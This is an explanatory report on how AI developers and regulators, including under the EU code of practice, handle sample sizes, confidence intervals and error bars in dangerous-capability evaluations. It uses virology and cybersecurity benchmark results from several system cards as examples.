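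The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to test their models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which includes internal validity, meaning that results are as accurate as possible within the test setting. The glossary lists ways a company may demonstrate this, including "large enough sample sizes", measuring statistical significance and power, and rerunning tests under different conditions. These are examples, so a company could choose other ways. The chapter doesn't specify how large a sample is large enough or mention confidence intervals.

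| | Miller | STREAM | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Report it, with the number of clusters | Report it | Large enough samples, as an example |
| Number of runs | Enough to make run noise small | Report it, for full credit | Repeated tests, as an example |
| Interval | Standard error with every score | Any suitable measure | Not mentioned |
| Significance | Test paired differences and plan for power | Not required | Significance and power, as examples |
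| Who is bound | Nobody | Nobody | Companies that sign |

The EU code lets a company classify a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one that has already been through the full process. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the older one on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The classification can exempt the company from outside testing, six-monthly updates to its report and publication of a summary.

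On small suites, a more capable model could meet this condition by luck. Suppose an old model has a true rate of 45% and a new one has 55%. On 40 items each, the new model scores no higher than the old one about 22% of the time. The chance of this happening on both of two independent suites is about 5%, so applying the condition to every benchmark helps.

The chapter also tells companies to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", but gives no number. Under a strict version, a company might have to show that the new model was at most 5 percentage points better, with a 5% risk of error. If the two models were equally capable, the company would need about 1,240 items for each to have an 80% chance of showing this. If both models took the same items and their results had a correlation of 0.5, about 620 would be enough. Of the fifteen suites tabulated at the start,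 only ExploitGym is that large.

### How often developers report uncertainty

Academic benchmark papers seldom report error bars. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from the research literature and found that statistical testing was rare. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports their finding as 16% of papers using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 and used a language model for the first round of screening.

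The 16% figure is not an estimate for system cards, because Bean and colleagues mainly reviewed academic work. Their method can miss benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which include many dangerous-capability suites.

The closest equivalent for system cards is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, in which Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded three cards from spring 2025 against STREAM. They chose the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were unusually detailed for the time. Even so, there were seven criteria, of the 23 they summarised, that none of the cards met even partially.

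Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all used a version of SecureBio's virology questions. Google gave labelled confidence intervals without human scores, while the other two gave human scores without labelled intervals, so readers of any one company's card couldn't tell whether the gap between the model and the experts was larger than the error.

Reporting on these questions has improved since then, though not on every test:

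| Card | Test | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | Virology questions | No labelled interval |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Virology questions | No labelled interval |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Virology questions | Labelled intervals |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Virology questions | One standard deviation over ten runs |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Virology questions | 95% bootstrap interval |
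| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Two long-form virology tasks | No interval |

Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card reports an interval and an expert average for the virology questions. It gives no interval for the 0.81 score on a long-form task, where an interval matters most because the threshold is 0.80.

The number of items is the most useful single figure a developer can add to a score. Reed and colleagues describe a private Anthropic test with 33 questions on biological weapons. From that number, a reader can calculate that a score near 50% has a 95% interval of about 17 points either way, if the questions are independent and the model took each one once. The number of runs doesn't allow this calculation, because it doesn't show how much error comes from the choice of items. The September 2026 cards from Anthropic and OpenAI are fairly good by this standard, since they give item counts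 for most of their suites. OpenAI gave no item count for either score when it claimed in 2025 that results on hacking challenges had risen from 27% to 76%.

### One score with several error bars

Readers can misinterpret the error bars that developers report. Suppose a model solves 20 of 40 items, the danger threshold is 60%, and the developer reports 50% ± 8, where 8 is one standard error. A reader who mistakes this for a 95% interval would think the range is 42% to 58% and conclude that the model is safely below the threshold.

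The actual 95% interval is 35% to 65%, which includes the threshold. A range of one standard error on either side of the score contains the true rate only about 68% of the time. A model with a true rate of exactly 60% would score 50% or less in about 13% of such tests, so this score is weak evidence that the model is below the threshold.

Several different figures can follow the same score. SecureBio's result for GPT-5 on the virology questions was 41.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. If SecureBio used all 322 questions and marked each answer right or wrong, it could have printed any of these:

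| Figure after 41.4% | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ± 0.5 | Standard error of the ten-run average, on these questions only |
| ± 1.1 | 95% interval on these questions only |
| ± 1.7 | Standard deviation of a single run |
| ± 2.2 | Standard error for virology troubleshooting in general |
| ± 4.4 | 95% interval for virology troubleshooting in general |

The largest figure is about eight times the smallest, and each of the five is correct for some purpose. A reader comparing GPT-5 with a model from another company could find a significant difference or none, depending on which figure each company reported.

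*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) includes a checklist for authors that would prevent most of this confusion. Authors have to state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, which sources of variation it covers and how they calculated it. They may use bars of one standard error if they say so. The checklist also warns against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, as the Wald interval does when a model solves nine items out of ten.

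A labelled error bar can still be miscalculated. Miller concluded that some of the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models were probably too narrow, because Meta had not accounted for clusters of questions about the same passage. He also concluded that others were probably too wide, because Meta had used the pass-or-fail formula for tests that give partial credit. A developer could avoid both faults with one sentence in a system card, such as "95% Wilson interval, one run per item, 60 independent items".

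### Whether error bars give false precision

Some of the largest errors in dangerous-capability tests do not come from sampling. The tester may not have brought out everything the model can do, the model may have seen the answers in training, the grader may make mistakes, or the items may have little to do with a real attack. A confidence interval accounts for none of these errors, but it looks like a complete statement of the uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* makes the related point that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still cover too little of the ability it is meant to measure.

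In OpenAI's o3 card, both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59% on a version of the virology questions with one correct option each. When SecureBio later tested them with its recommended format, in which the model has to pick every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format had reached their ceiling. Narrow intervals around the two 59% scores would only have made readers more confident that o3 was no better than o1.

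The usual reply is that an error bar shows only the minimum uncertainty. If sampling error alone makes a result inconclusive, nobody has to settle how good the elicitation was. This applies to Anthropic's two long-form virology tasks if they are treated as a sample of a broader ability. Leaving out the interval also doesn't make the other errors easier to see. Astra's score of 38 out of 60 looks more precise when reported as "63.33%" than as its 95% Wilson interval, "51% to 74%".

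The objection that error bars give false precision is more serious for large suites than for small ones. Suppose a model's true rate is 50%. If the grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones, the expected score falls by 4 points. If instead one item in eight has leaked into the training data and the model always solves those items, the expected score rises by about 6 points. With 40 items, the 95% interval extends about 15 points either way and will usually still contain the true rate despite either fault. With 869 items, it extends only about 3 points, which is less than the error from either fault. Weak elicitation is an exception because it can lower a score by more than the 15 points that a 40-item interval allows for.

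Developers can measure some of these other errors and report them separately. STREAM requires them to disclose whether they checked an automated grader against people or another automated grader. It also requires them to report how the score changed under other test conditions, such as different tools or safeguards, or to state that they didn't try any. Astra's tacit-knowledge result depends heavily on how refusals are counted, so a reader needs the score under each way of counting them, with an interval for each score.

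The EU code deals with these errors through its safety margin. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, the margin must account for weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. It makes sense to cover sampling error in the same margin, because the margin applies to the decision rather than to a single score. But a company that doesn't calculate the sampling error first can't tell whether its margin is wide enough to cover it.

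### What developers can publish about secret items

A developer can publish the number of items, clusters and runs, the interval, and the method used to calculate it without revealing any question. Developers have good reasons to keep the questions secret, since some contain dangerous information and any published question can end up in training data.

OpenAI could go further and publish a table with one row per item, containing a random label for the item, another for its cluster, and the number of successes and attempts. For TroubleshootingBench, the table would have 156 rows and 52 cluster labels. Outsiders could use it to calculate a clustered standard error, separate run noise from differences between items, and compare two of OpenAI's models item by item, without learning what any question was about.

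A developer that considers even this table too revealing can publish the correlation between two models' results instead. Miller gives the formula that turns it into a paired comparison:

standard error of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B )

With 40 items and scores near 50%, a reported correlation of 0.5 lowers the standard error of the difference from 11.2 points to 7.9.

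Publishing results for named topics is riskier than publishing totals. From a table showing that a model fails at most laboratory techniques but succeeds at one, an attacker would learn where the model is most useful. Random cluster labels avoid this problem, but they prevent outsiders from checking whether the developer grouped the items sensibly.

In such cases, STREAM allows the developer to leave the sensitive details out of the card and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which then provides a statement for the card. McCaslin and colleagues don't deduct points for details withheld this way. The outside body could also check the clusters and recalculate the intervals from the full data, although STREAM doesn't require this.

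STREAM's request for a sample item is harder to meet with a small suite. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one question carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test. That is true of a suite with 322 questions, but one item is a tenth of a ten-item suite and half of Anthropic's long-form virology suite. STREAM allows developers to redact the dangerous parts. They could also publish a retired or rejected item, provided they explained how it differed from the items in use.

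Under the EU code, regulators see far more than the public does. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, redacted only where national security law requires it. The report includes all test results relevant to the risks and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Companies have to publish only a summary with high-level descriptions, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A company could therefore give the AI Office every interval without publishing any.
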